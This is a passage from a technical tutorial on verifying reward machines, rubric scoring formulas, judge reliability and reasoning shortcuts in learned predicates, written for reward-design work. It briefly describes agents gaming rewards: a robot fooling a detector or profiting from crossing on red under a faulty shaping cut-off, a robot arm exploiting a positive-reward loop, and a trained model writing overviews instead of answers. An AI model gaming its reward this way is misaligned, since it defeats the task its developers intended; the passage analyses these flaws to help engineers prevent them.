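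Three separate detectors can also produce the other four label sets. Two rows now match {p, r} and {p, d, r} in Start, and two match {d, r} and {p, d, r} in Carrying. These four of the 16 cases fail, and their outcome depends on which row the code tries first. If it tries d before r, {d, r} gives a reward of 1 for a delivery made while crossing on red. The one-sided proof also fails, because its first step relied on the r detector never outputting yes in a rewarded run.

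One repair is to write the longer conditions, as example B does. Another is to put a filter between the detectors and the machine that sends on only r whenever there is a yes on r. Only {}, {p}, {d}, {p, d} and {r} can then reach the machine, and all ten cases pass with the short table. The engineer can use polarity to decide which yeses the filter should delete. This filter deletes only yeses on p and d, so it can add missed pick-ups and deliveries, which the one-sided claim allows. A filter that kept d and deleted r would also pass all the cases, but the machine would then reward unsafe deliveries.

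A single network that classifies events as "nothing", "pick-up", "delivery" or "red crossing" also gives only one label at a time, but real events can coincide. If the robot hands over the parcel while standing in a road it entered on red, the network has to omit one of the two events, and it may well omit the red crossing. This design gives the engineer a clean proof about the rules but makes the detector less useful.

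### Extra reward for progress

A robot that earns nothing until it delivers may take a long time to find its first reward. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards along the way, and the faulty 0.1 shows how this can go wrong. *Potential-based shaping* avoids the problem. It gives each situation a number Φ, the potential, and adds

γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

to the reward at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues, which states that this never changes which policies are best.

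They compute the potentials from the machine itself. They calculate each state's discounted value in almost the same way as the bound on total reward, and the potential is the negative of that value. In example B with γ = 0.9, the potential Φ is −0.9 in Start, −1 in Carrying and 0 in both terminal states. The extra reward is then 0.09 for each step that stays in Start and 0.1 for each step that stays in Carrying.

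The extra rewards don't change which of two runs scores higher, even though crossing on red gives an extra 1 for moving from Carrying to Rejecting. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out the same oddity in their coffee task, where the agent gets 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is γ^T Φ(last) − Φ(first). With Φ = 0 at the end, this sum is 0.9 for every run. A delivery in two steps gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and an immediate red crossing gets 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, so the delivery still ranks higher.

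The cancelling depends on every run ending with the same potential, so the engineer should check what the code does at a time limit. If the code stops an idle robot after ten steps and leaves the potential at −0.9, the robot's extra reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9^10, or about 0.59. Crossing on red at once brings an extra 0.9. Both runs earned 0 under the original rules, but now the robot earns more by crossing on red than by waiting. Counting the potential as 0 at the cut-off makes the two runs equal again.

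With learned predicates, the theorem applies to the reward that the verdicts produce. If the best policy for that reward is to fool the d detector, shaping leaves it the best policy and may help the robot find it sooner. The situation is better if the reward uses true labels, which are available in a simulator, and only the potential uses verdicts. Errors in the verdicts then cancel along with the rest of the extra reward and can affect only the speed of learning. Shaping doesn't always speed up learning, though. In the experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, it helped ordinary Q-learning on grid worlds but didn't help in continuous environments.

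### Machines that language models write

Writing these machines by hand takes expertise, so some researchers have automated it. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) give a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, GPT-4o in most of their tasks) a task description and an image of the environment. The model writes a reward machine, a Python function for each event, and a plain-language instruction for each state. A second model then criticises the result and the first revises it, for several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round.

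The agents trained with these machines solved long tasks on which the comparison methods made no progress, such as finding a key to a room that holds the key to another room. The labelling functions for these grid tasks read the simulator's variables, so they contain no learned predicate. Creus Castanver and colleagues note that an event could also be a query to another model.

The critic's instructions, which include looking for missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops and reward sizes that would allow reward hacking, overlap with the static checks. But the critic judges the machine by reading it, without trying every case as a search program would. Creus Castanver and colleagues leave formal verification to future work. They used another language model to judge the correctness of 1,000 further machines, though a program could have checked the structure of all of them in seconds.

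The checks find several faults in their printed machines. The machine for a Minecraft-like game moves to a state, u4, that is missing from its list of states. Only one of its four reward entries, the one for collecting wood, matches a transition, so the machine as printed gives no reward for stone, iron or the diamond. The trained agent still learned the whole sequence, so the code that ran probably differed from the listing.

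The reward machine for the robot-arm tasks contains a loop with a positive total reward. It gives 0.20 for getting near the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then subtracts only 0.40 for letting go, which returns the machine to its initial state. The arm can therefore gain 0.20 each time it repeats the loop, even if every label is correct. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove that their machines preserve the best policy if, among other conditions, no loop has a positive total. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but this one doesn't, even though a person had adjusted its reward values.

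The loop may not have done much damage in practice. At their discount factor of 0.99, an arm that made one transition per step could earn about 6.9 from looping forever, against about 2.8 from going straight to success. If each transition takes ten steps, which is more realistic for a gripper, the figures are about 0.9 and 2.3, so finishing is better. The arm also gets a separate reward for success. In most of these tasks, the arm succeeded more often with the machine than without it.

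The same machine has overlapping rows. While the arm holds the object, "object near goal" leads to one state with a reward of 0.80 and "success" leads to another with 1.50. An object that has reached the goal is presumably also near it, and the listing gives no order of priority. The critic's instructions cover missing events but not events that happen together.

The critic and the human reviewers can also find problems that no search of the machine would. In one task, the first draft had no specific transition for an agent that drops its key. The structural check would have passed, because an "else" row covered the dropped key and every label set still had exactly one row. A person noticed the gap by thinking about the task. In another task, the function for "entered goal room" tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, under a comment that begins "Example check".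 A proof about the machine holds whatever that function returns, so someone has to look at the map to tell whether those columns are the goal room.

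## Checking a rubric's scoring formula for monotonicity and per-criterion credit

A rubric has no states and no order of events, so an engineer can check its formula with arithmetic instead of a search. Two properties are especially useful to check. A formula is *monotone* if changing a verdict for the better never lowers the reward. It gives *per-criterion credit* if a reader can tell how much each criterion added to the reward. Both properties depend on how the formula combines the verdicts, which varies between rubrics.

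### From rule-based rewards to rubrics

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a formula of this kind at OpenAI to teach a chatbot when to refuse. They broke the company's policy into propositions such as "the reply contains a short apology" and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. They also multiplied these probabilities to sort replies into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities and products. They fitted the weights so that, wherever the policy ranks one reply above another, the better reply scores higher by a margin. The total reward adds this sum to the score from a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness.

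Human evaluators found that the resulting chatbot avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and needless refusals 97% of the time. A chatbot trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 85%, and one trained only to be helpful scored 94% and 98%.

A program fits the weights, so the first step is to check their signs. Nothing in the fitting method forces "contains judgmental language" to have a negative weight. The reward model limits what anyone can prove, because its score changes with the text and can leave a reply with better verdicts with a lower total. Mu and colleagues measured how often a flawed reply outscored the ideal one on held-out examples, and found that adding the rules made this much rarer.

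Gunjal and colleagues removed the reward model and took the whole reward from a separate rubric for each prompt. One list of general criteria for all prompts worked less well because it missed what each question required.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to everyday instructions. A language model wrote checklists for 130,000 of them, and a judge scored each item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts. For items that code can check, such as "contains the letter R at least three times", the method averages the judge's score with a program's score of 0 or 100. A reply that fails the program's check can therefore still get half the points for that item. The model was trained to prefer whichever of two replies had the higher weighted average across items. This was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks,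 although a conventional reward model did much better on one of them. In early runs the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item to every checklist asking whether the reply addresses the request directly.

Recent designs use different scoring formulas. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every criterion equal weight, so the reward is the fraction of criteria passed. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) labels each criterion a hard rule or a principle before combining the verdicts. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the weights depend on the judge's confidence.

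### Deductions, vetoes and single ratings

The alternative to example A's veto is a five-point deduction for danger. This kind of scoring has two common forms. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts points for a fault, while Mahmoud and colleagues add points for avoiding it.

| Method | Reward in example A | All three criteria met, but dangerous | No criterion met, no danger |
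|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract for the fault | (5g1 + 3g2 + 2g3 − 5v)/10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pay for avoiding it | (5g1 + 3g2 + 2g3 + 5(1 − v))/15 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Veto | (1 − v)(5g1 + 3g2 + 2g3)/10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single rating | A judge's number from 1 to 10, rescaled | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

The first two formulas rank all replies to a prompt identically, because multiplying the first by 10, adding 5 and dividing by 15 gives the second. The veto ranks replies differently because it gives a dangerous reply the same score as a harmless one that meets no criterion.

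A large enough deduction can achieve most of what a veto does. If dangerous replies lose 11 points, the best dangerous reply gets −0.1 and the worst safe one gets 0, so every safe reply scores higher than every dangerous one. Unlike the veto, this deduction still ranks dangerous replies against each other, which provides a training signal even when a model produces only dangerous replies. However, the reward can now fall as low as −1.1.

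An item's label can suggest a veto that the scoring formula doesn't contain. Gunjal and colleagues tell the model that writes their medical rubrics that a response is invalid if it misses an "essential" item, but their score is a weighted sum in which such an item just has a weight of 1.0. One of their printed rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. It has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets every item except the essential one on a safe dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

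The sign of a negative criterion needs checking too. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a literal yes means that the answer has the fault. A pitfall in the science example begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume", so a yes means that the answer is free of the fault. Both are printed with a weight of −1, but the explicit sum gives pitfalls a weight of +0.9 because it assumes they are all phrased positively. If the criteria are read literally, the positive weight rewards the medical omission and the negative weight penalises the correct science answer, so one criterion has to be reworded before the same sign can work for both.

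Grading tools also differ in how they mark prohibitions. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026) defines "met" to mean that the described thing is present, while the prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) counts a prohibition as satisfied only when the forbidden thing is absent. If v follows the wrong convention, the formula in example A gives safe replies 0 and dangerous ones the full score. Scoring one clearly safe reply and one clearly dangerous one will reveal the mistake.

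Rewording a criterion to mean its opposite can also change how the judge applies it, not only its sign in the formula. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which a language model reversed the meaning of each criterion while the reply stayed the same. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so in only 17% of cases for replies from one model and 32% for replies from another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model wrote them. Even so, a judge may treat "contains dangerous advice" and "avoids dangerous advice" differently although they are interchangeable in algebra, so an engineer should measure the judge on the wording actually used.

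#### Leaving the sum to the judge

Gunjal and colleagues call their single rating for the whole rubric *implicit* aggregation. They instruct the judge to consider all the criteria together and to give a lower score to a response that violates several. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Training with the explicit sum also improved on the original model.

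The implicit rating and the explicit sum differ in both how they judge a response and how they combine the criteria, so the implicit rating's lead can't be attributed to the formula alone. A third version would separate the two effects by having one call return a verdict on every criterion and a fixed formula add the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues note that the weights can be hard to tune, and leave the choice between the methods to practitioners.

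When the judge gives only a single rating, very little can be proved about the reward. It stays in range if the program rejects ratings outside 1 to 10. But meeting another criterion could lower the rating, and dangerous advice might not reduce it to the minimum. People have to test the judge on examples to see whether either happens. The log contains only the rating, without verdicts on individual criteria, so nobody can recompute old rewards under new weights or find out which criterion lowered a reply's rating.

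### Proving that a yes never lowers the reward

To prove that the formula in example A is monotone in g1, change g1 from 0 to 1 and hold everything else fixed:

R(g1 = 1) − R(g1 = 0) = (1 − v) × 5/10.

Since v is 0 or 1, the difference is 0.5 or 0, so it is never negative. The same calculation gives (1 − v) × 3/10 for g2 and (1 − v) × 2/10 for g3. If several positive verdicts turn to yes together, the change can be split into steps that each turn one verdict to yes. No step lowers the reward, so the whole change can't either.

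By contrast, changing the veto v from 0 to 1 never raises the reward, because the reward changes by −(5g1 + 3g2 + 2g3)/10, which is zero or negative. A program can confirm all of this by comparing the 32 pairs of combinations that differ in one verdict.

The check is even simpler for a plain weighted sum. A yes on a criterion changes the reward by that criterion's weight divided by a fixed positive total, so an engineer only has to check the sign of each weight. For a rubric with 20 criteria, that means checking 20 signs rather than over a million combinations of verdicts.

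Monotonicity doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking. In example A, a reply that only tells the person to call emergency services gets 0.5, the same as a reply that asks good questions and explains the urgency but never tells the person to call. Both changes of verdict from no to yes moved the reward in the right direction, yet most doctors would surely prefer the first reply. Raising the weight of g1 from 5 to 6 fixes this, because g1 then outweighs g2 and g3 together. Listing every combination of verdicts in order of reward is a good way to find such ties, but a person has to decide which ones matter.

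### Each criterion's share, and what a veto does to it

While v = 0, the formula in example A becomes

R = 0.5g1 + 0.3g2 + 0.2g3.

Each term is the exact amount its criterion adds to the score. A reply with a yes on g1 and g3 gets 0.7, with 0.5 from g1, the emergency instruction, and 0.2 from g3, the explanation. We can also use the formula to calculate how a different answer would have changed the score. A yes on g2 would have added 0.3, whichever other criteria the reply met.

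When v = 1, every share is 0. The yes on g1 that was worth 0.5 is worth nothing, and changing g2 or g3 makes no difference. So the value of a yes on g1 depends on v.

The veto has no fixed value either. It lowers the reward by 1.0 for a reply that meets all three criteria, by 0.2 for a reply that meets only g3, and by nothing for an empty reply. With two vetoes, checking one verdict at a time is misleading. Suppose a second veto, for inventing a medical record, multiplies the reward by (1 − w). If both fire on a reply that meets all three criteria, removing either one leaves the reward at 0, so each appears to have no effect even though together they lowered the reward from 1.0 to 0.

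The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, assigns credits that always sum to that total. It introduces the verdicts in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. For a reply with three yeses and the original veto, it assigns 0.25 to g1, 0.15 to g2, 0.1 to g3 and −0.5 to v, for a total of 0. Losing g1 would leave this reply's reward at 0, but a model developer who reads "0.25 for g1" may think it would lower the reward by 0.25. A clearer report gives the points before the veto, the veto's verdict and the final reward.

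Multiplying probabilities causes a similar problem in the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues. The class scores depend on several propositions, so the effect of one proposition changes with the others. Its entry in the table of weights therefore doesn't show its full effect.

### Why a better reply can get a lower reward

The proof of monotonicity compares two sets of verdicts that differ in only one verdict. But two versions of a reply may differ in several, even if the writer meant to improve only one thing.

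Suppose a reply that tells the person to call an ambulance and explains why gets a reward of 0.7. The model then learns to add a useful question, such as "While you wait, can you tell me what medicines you take?" The judge now gives a yes on g2, but it also reads the question as an invitation to keep chatting instead of calling, and changes g1 to no. The reward falls to 0.5. If the judge mistakes the question for advice to delay treatment, v becomes 1 and the reward falls to 0. In both cases the reward fell even though the reply got better and the formula treated the verdicts correctly.

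For the reward to be monotone in real quality, the judge would have to be monotone too. A real improvement could never change the verdict on a positive criterion from yes to no, or trigger the veto. We can't establish this by doing calculations on the formula.

Even a perfect judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. Yang and colleagues describe an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric covers only the capital, so the answer gets full marks and correcting the continent earns nothing more. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges given the rubric preferred a trained model to the original, while judges without the rubric rated the trained model worse.

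People can avoid some of this when they write the criteria. Yang and colleagues require each criterion to check one thing and not to overlap with the others, so that a reply can fail any one of them while passing the rest. In example A, g2 covers both symptoms and medicines, so a reply that improves from mentioning neither to mentioning one gains no credit. Splitting g2 into two criteria would reward that partial improvement. If two criteria overlap, a single sentence can earn points twice, and the written weights understate its value.

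### One judge call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

An engineer can send the judge each question separately, or send the whole rubric and ask for a list of verdicts. The scoring formula and the proofs about it are the same either way, but one verdict can influence another when the judge gives them all in one response.

If the judge scores each criterion in a separate call, its answer on g1 depends only on the prompt, the reply and the wording of g1, so editing g3 can't affect it. An engineer can test this by adding a criterion and rerunning the judge with the same settings. The verdicts on the old criteria should change no more than they do between identical runs. If the judge scores all the criteria in one call, its answer on g1 can also depend on the wording of the other criteria, their order and the verdicts it has already written. Anyone who rewrites one criterion then has to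 measure all the others again.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two arrangements on medical and scientific questions, using the majority vote of three stronger models as the reference. The joint call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made a 3-billion-parameter judge output "yes" more often at every position in the rubric, with much larger increases in the early and middle positions than near the end. Moving a criterion within the rubric could therefore change its verdict. A 20-billion-parameter judge was much less affected. Models trained with joint calls got the higher average test score in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

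Stronger judges seem to have less trouble scoring all the criteria in one call. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three recent commercial models on sets of human-labelled examples, using both a single call for all criteria and a separate call for each. Individual accuracies changed, but their main conclusions about cost, accuracy and shared errors stayed the same. They kept separate calls as their main method because of the *halo effect*, in which a general impression of a piece of work influences the score on each criterion. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, but Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost rises by a much smaller factor.

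People show the halo effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined twelve language models that scored essays on several traits. On the two essay sets where the comparison used the same scoring scheme, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

The verdicts aren't independent even when each comes from a separate call, because every call reads the same reply. A confident tone can lead the judge to answer yes on both g1 and g3, and misreading one sentence can lead it to answer no on both. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* tells the judge to ignore overall quality, and *Autorubric* also tells it to evaluate the criterion independently. Only measurement can show whether the judge follows these instructions.

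### From credit in the reward to credit in the update

A criterion can supply half of a reply's reward and still have no effect on what the model learns. This happens with *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the training method that Gunjal, Mahmoud and Zhang and their colleagues all use. GRPO draws several replies to the same prompt and compares their rewards. In its usual form, each reply gets an *advantage*:

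advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In one example, four replies to the person with chest pain all have v = 0, and their mean reward is 0.75.

| Reply | g1 | g2 | g3 | Reward | Reward minus mean | Part from g1 | Part from g2 | Part from g3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
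| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.10 |

Each criterion's part of the advantage, before scaling, is its share of the reward minus its average share in the group. All four replies tell the person to call emergency services, so g1 adds 0.5 to each reward and subtracting the mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.18, gives advantages of about 1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and −1.39. Reply 2 has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely even though it contains the most important instruction and a good explanation.

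Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the weights. Suppose three replies meet every criterion and the fourth misses only g3, the explanation, which has a weight of 2. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, and the advantages are 0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the fourth misses only g1 instead, which has a weight of 5, its reward drops to 0.5 but the advantages are the same. The weights affect the advantages only when replies in the same group differ on more than one criterion.

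A veto on one reply can make a criterion affect training again even though every reply passed it. With v = 1 for reply 1 in the table, the rewards become 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.5. Reply 1 loses its 0.5 for g1 and the others keep theirs, so g1 now raises each of the other three by 0.125 relative to the mean and lowers reply 1 by 0.375. Reply 2 moves from 0.05 below the mean to 0.2 above it, so training now makes it more likely, although its text, verdicts and reward haven't changed.

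If all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the group's mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens when every reply is perfect or when every reply triggers the veto. Zhang and colleagues track the share of groups in which all rewards are equal and the share of reply pairs with equal rewards. In a group of eight with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. In all eight settings, joint judge calls increased the share of groups in which all rewards are equal.

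Asking the judge to rate each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings. Models trained on these ratings had a higher average score than models trained on yes/no verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the larger judge, even though that judge's ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than its yes/no verdicts did. In example A, an engineer can use such ratings for g1, g2 and g3, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and keep v as a yes or no to preserve the full veto.

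## Establishing what each learned predicate detects

To find out whether a yes on g1 means that the reply tells the person to call an ambulance, people have to read replies, decide for themselves whether each one does, and compare their answers with the verdicts. No calculation on a formula can show this. People have to check the verdicts on the parcel robot's images in the same way.

### Agreeing on the true answer

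The designation of each letter covers the ordinary cases, but labellers also need a decision rule for the awkward ones. For r, "the robot crosses on red", it might read:

- Answer yes if any wheel passes the stop line while the robot's light is red.
- Answer no if the robot passed the line on green or amber and the light turned red behind it.
- Answer "can't tell" if no recording shows the light at that moment.

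The labellers should have more information than the detector, such as footage from every camera and the traffic light's log. If they see only the detector's image, they may miss the same crossings as the detector and conclude that it works.

Several people should label the same sample without conferring. The sample needs rare and borderline cases, and a random draw contains few of them. If one crossing in fifty is on red, 100 random crossings include about two red ones. The engineer can find more in the traffic-light logs or stage them on a closed track. Searching only the crossings the detector flagged would leave out the ones it missed. Adding these cases makes red crossings look more common than they are, so any overall pass rate computed from the sample needs correcting.

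Raw agreement between labellers can be misleading when yeses are rare. Suppose two doctors check 100 replies for dangerous advice. Both flag the same two, each flags three more that the other passes, and neither flags the remaining 92. They agree on 94% of the replies, but on only two of the eight that either of them flagged. *Cohen's kappa* is a standard measure that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

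Each doctor flags 5% of replies, so they would agree by chance on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. That gives κ = 0.035/0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors should discuss the six disputed replies, revise the decision rule and label a fresh batch. If they still disagree, such replies have no settled correct label, and an error rate measured on them means little.

### Two error rates for each predicate

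Suppose people have labelled 1,000 crossings, and the engineer compares their answers with the verdicts on r.

| | Verdict yes | Verdict no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crossed on red | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Robot did not cross on red | 10 | 970 | 980 |

The detector is right 980 times out of 1,000, but it misses half of the red crossings. A detector that always output "no" would have the same 98% accuracy.

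The engineer should therefore report false negatives as a share of the true yeses (10 of 20, or 50%) and false positives as a share of the true noes (10 of 980, or about 1%). Given the polarity of each proposition, false negatives matter most for r and false positives for p and d. With only 20 red crossings, a 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure runs from about 27% to 73%.

One pair of rates can also hide a problem that occurs only in some conditions. Suppose all ten missed crossings happened at night, but only two of the detected ones did. The detector then misses ten of the twelve red crossings at night and none during the day. Zheng and colleagues argue that a perception component should come with a statement of the operating conditions under which its outputs are expected to be reliable. A separate table for each condition provides the evidence for that statement.

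Language-model judges can also err mostly in one direction. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites research in which judges rejected fewer than a quarter of the outputs that deserved rejection. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that approves everything is still 90% accurate. In example A, a judge with this bias would give too many yeses on g1, g2 and g3, and would probably also miss dangerous advice.

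### Pairs that differ in one respect

Properties tend to occur together in recorded data. Replies that tell people to call an ambulance usually sound urgent, so a judge that responds only to urgent wording could have low error rates on a random sample. Paired examples can separate the advice to call an ambulance from the urgent wording.

Some pairs should differ only in the named property, so the verdict should change. For g1, the engineer can take a good reply and replace "Call an ambulance now" with "See your doctor this week" while keeping the urgent tone. For r, the robot can make the same crossing on a test track, first with the light red and then with it green.

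Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, so the verdict should stay the same. The engineer might turn a reply's paragraphs into bullet points, lengthen the reply without adding content, or film the same crossing in the rain. Both tests are necessary. A judge that always answers no never changes its verdict, so it passes every test with an irrelevant change and fails every test with a relevant one.

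The irrelevant changes should include changes to the other propositions in the rule. For example, adding a pedestrian to the scene should not change the verdict on r. People should also check the pairs, particularly if a language model wrote them. Rewording "Call an ambulance now" as "It may be worth calling an ambulance" could change the true answer to g1, even though it looks harmless.

### Predicates trained only through the rule

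Labelling every predicate takes a lot of work. An easier method is to record only the correct final output, such as whether a car should stop, and leave the individual predicates unlabelled. The engineer then connects a neural network to the known rule and trains the network until the rule's output matches the recorded output.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system applies its rule and gets the final outputs right even though its learned predicates mean something other than their names. The main example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The table gives each detector's results in the order pedestrian, red light.

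| In the image | Correct detectors | Swapped detectors | "Red light" fires for either | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no, no | no, no | no, no | Go |
| Pedestrian only | yes, no | no, yes | no, yes | Stop |
| Red light only | no, yes | yes, no | no, yes | Stop |
| Both | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, yes | Stop |

All three sets of detectors produce the same driving decisions, so the training data can't distinguish them. A network that sees the whole image must report an empty road as empty, but it can report each of the other three situations as any of the three verdict pairs that lead to "stop". That makes 3³ = 27 assignments with the same driving decisions, and 26 of them are wrong.

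More images of the same kind don't help, because all 27 assignments fit every image perfectly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) distinguishes these cases from ordinary training failures, which better training or more examples can in principle fix.

The car drives correctly with swapped detectors, but reusing them in another system can cause errors. Marconato and colleagues imagine giving them to an ambulance that may cross on red in an emergency. The system reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. The swap also makes the car's explanations wrong, because it attributes a stop for a pedestrian to a red light. A formal proof that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" verdict is yes would show that it stops for red lights, not for pedestrians.

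*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. A network trained only on the rule "every pick-up is followed by a delivery" can learn never to report a pick-up. The rule then always holds, so training does not teach the network to recognise deliveries.

#### When shortcuts arise

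Shortcuts can arise only when a rule gives the same output for different combinations of verdicts. Marconato and colleagues contrast "or" with the rule 2a + b, where a and b are 0 or 1. The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the output reveals both verdicts, and no shortcut is possible if the training data include all four.

The other conditions concern the training. The data may omit the combinations that would expose a wrong meaning, the training objective may not penalise it, and the network has to be flexible enough to learn it. In the driving example, it is enough to restrict the network so that the pedestrian detector sees only the road and the red-light detector sees only the traffic light, because the correct assignment is then the only one of the 27 that they can learn. But someone has to find the traffic light in every image, and Marconato and colleagues note that hand-drawn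 boxes are seldom available and automatic ones introduce errors.

The parcel robot's rule leaves less freedom in what its predicates can detect than the driving rule does, because order matters. Swapping p and d turns a pick-up followed by a delivery into a delivery followed by a pick-up, which earns nothing. If the training data contain every possible sequence, the only freedom left is at steps where the robot crosses on red, because the machine ignores p and d there. Real data contain fewer sequences, and if the robot picks up a parcel every time it visits the depot, a detector for "at the depot" fits the rewards as well as a detector for p does.

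Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the judge in example A until the total reward R matches doctors' overall scores. A reply that meets only g1 scores 0.5, and so does one that meets only g2 and g3, so the judge can confuse the two. This is another reason to raise the weight of g1 to 6. A score of 0 is more ambiguous because it fits all eight combinations with v = 1 as well as a harmless reply that meets no criterion. The judge could therefore learn to label useless but harmless replies as dangerous.

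### Neural reward machines

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, apply this kind of training to reinforcement learning. Their agent has a reward machine and receives rewards from the environment, but it doesn't know what the machine's symbols look like. A network assigns each observation a probability for every symbol. The machine then keeps a probability for each of its states:

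new state probabilities = Σ over symbols s of P(s) × (old state probabilities × M_s),

where M_s is the table of transitions for symbol s. Suppose the parcel robot's network gives "pick-up" a probability of 0.8 on the first image and "delivery" 0.5 on the second. The machine moves to Carrying with probability 0.8 and then to Accepting with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the run really earned a reward, training raises both probabilities. The agent alternates between practising the task and updating the network.

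In Minecraft-like grid worlds, agents trained this way earned almost as much reward as agents with the true labelling function, especially when the observation was only the agent's position. Recurrent networks, which have a memory but no access to the rule, generally did much worse.

High reward doesn't show that the symbols have the right meanings. One task is to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order, in a world that also has a gem and empty cells. The three targets can exchange names in 3! = 6 ways. The gem and the empty cell can each take either of their two names, so they can be labelled in four ways. That makes 24 labellings that fit every possible run, and only one is right. An agent that confuses the door with the lava can still complete the task, but its log will record the wrong object when it visits either one.

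Umili and colleagues wrote a program that finds all the relabellings no amount of data could rule out. Of the 3,125 possible relabellings, an average of about 27 remained for tasks made up of visits, and only about 6 for tasks that also required the agent to avoid something, including the correct labelling in each case. The search took less than a second, compared with about seven minutes for trying every relabelling, so an engineer can easily run it before collecting any data.

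The method works poorly when the agent gets a reward only for finishing the task, because the network then learns nothing from failed runs. Umili and colleagues add intermediate rewards based on the machine's distance from success. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses neural reward machines to learn the labelling function for many tasks and reports that this eases the problem.

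Both approaches still need a trustworthy source of rewards. For the parcel robot, people or instruments would have to mark whole runs as successes or failures before the network could learn p, d and r from them.

### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the predicates themselves. But a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of predicates and still be wrong on the others, so ruling out every shortcut this way may require labelling every combination. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia that needs only a few labelled examples per predicate. The network classifies an image by its similarity to these examples, which works if the predicates form separate clusters in the network's internal representation.

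Another remedy is to train the same detectors on a second rule. Adding the ambulance's rule to the driving example determines what the pedestrian detector detects, because in an emergency the correct decision depends only on whether there is a pedestrian. The number of wrong assignments falls from 26 to 3, and the remaining 3 all concern the red-light verdict when a pedestrian is also present. The choice of second task matters, as Marconato and colleagues show with a network that learns to read digits from their sums. In their two-example dataset, also training the network on products leaves only the correct reading, but training it on which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut.

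Methods that need no extra labels take less work but are less reliable. For example, the engineer can require the network to reconstruct the image from its outputs. This discourages it from giving two different things the same output, but it can still swap their outputs. In the review's comparison, none of the four remedies that researchers had tested on a driving dataset, including direct labelling, removed every shortcut.

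The engineer can look for any remaining shortcuts by training several networks to the same high accuracy and comparing their outputs. Where the networks disagree on "pedestrian", the rule hasn't fixed what the word means, and those images are the ones to label first. Agreement doesn't prove that the networks are free of shortcuts, since they may all have learned the same one.

### Why a prompted judge is different

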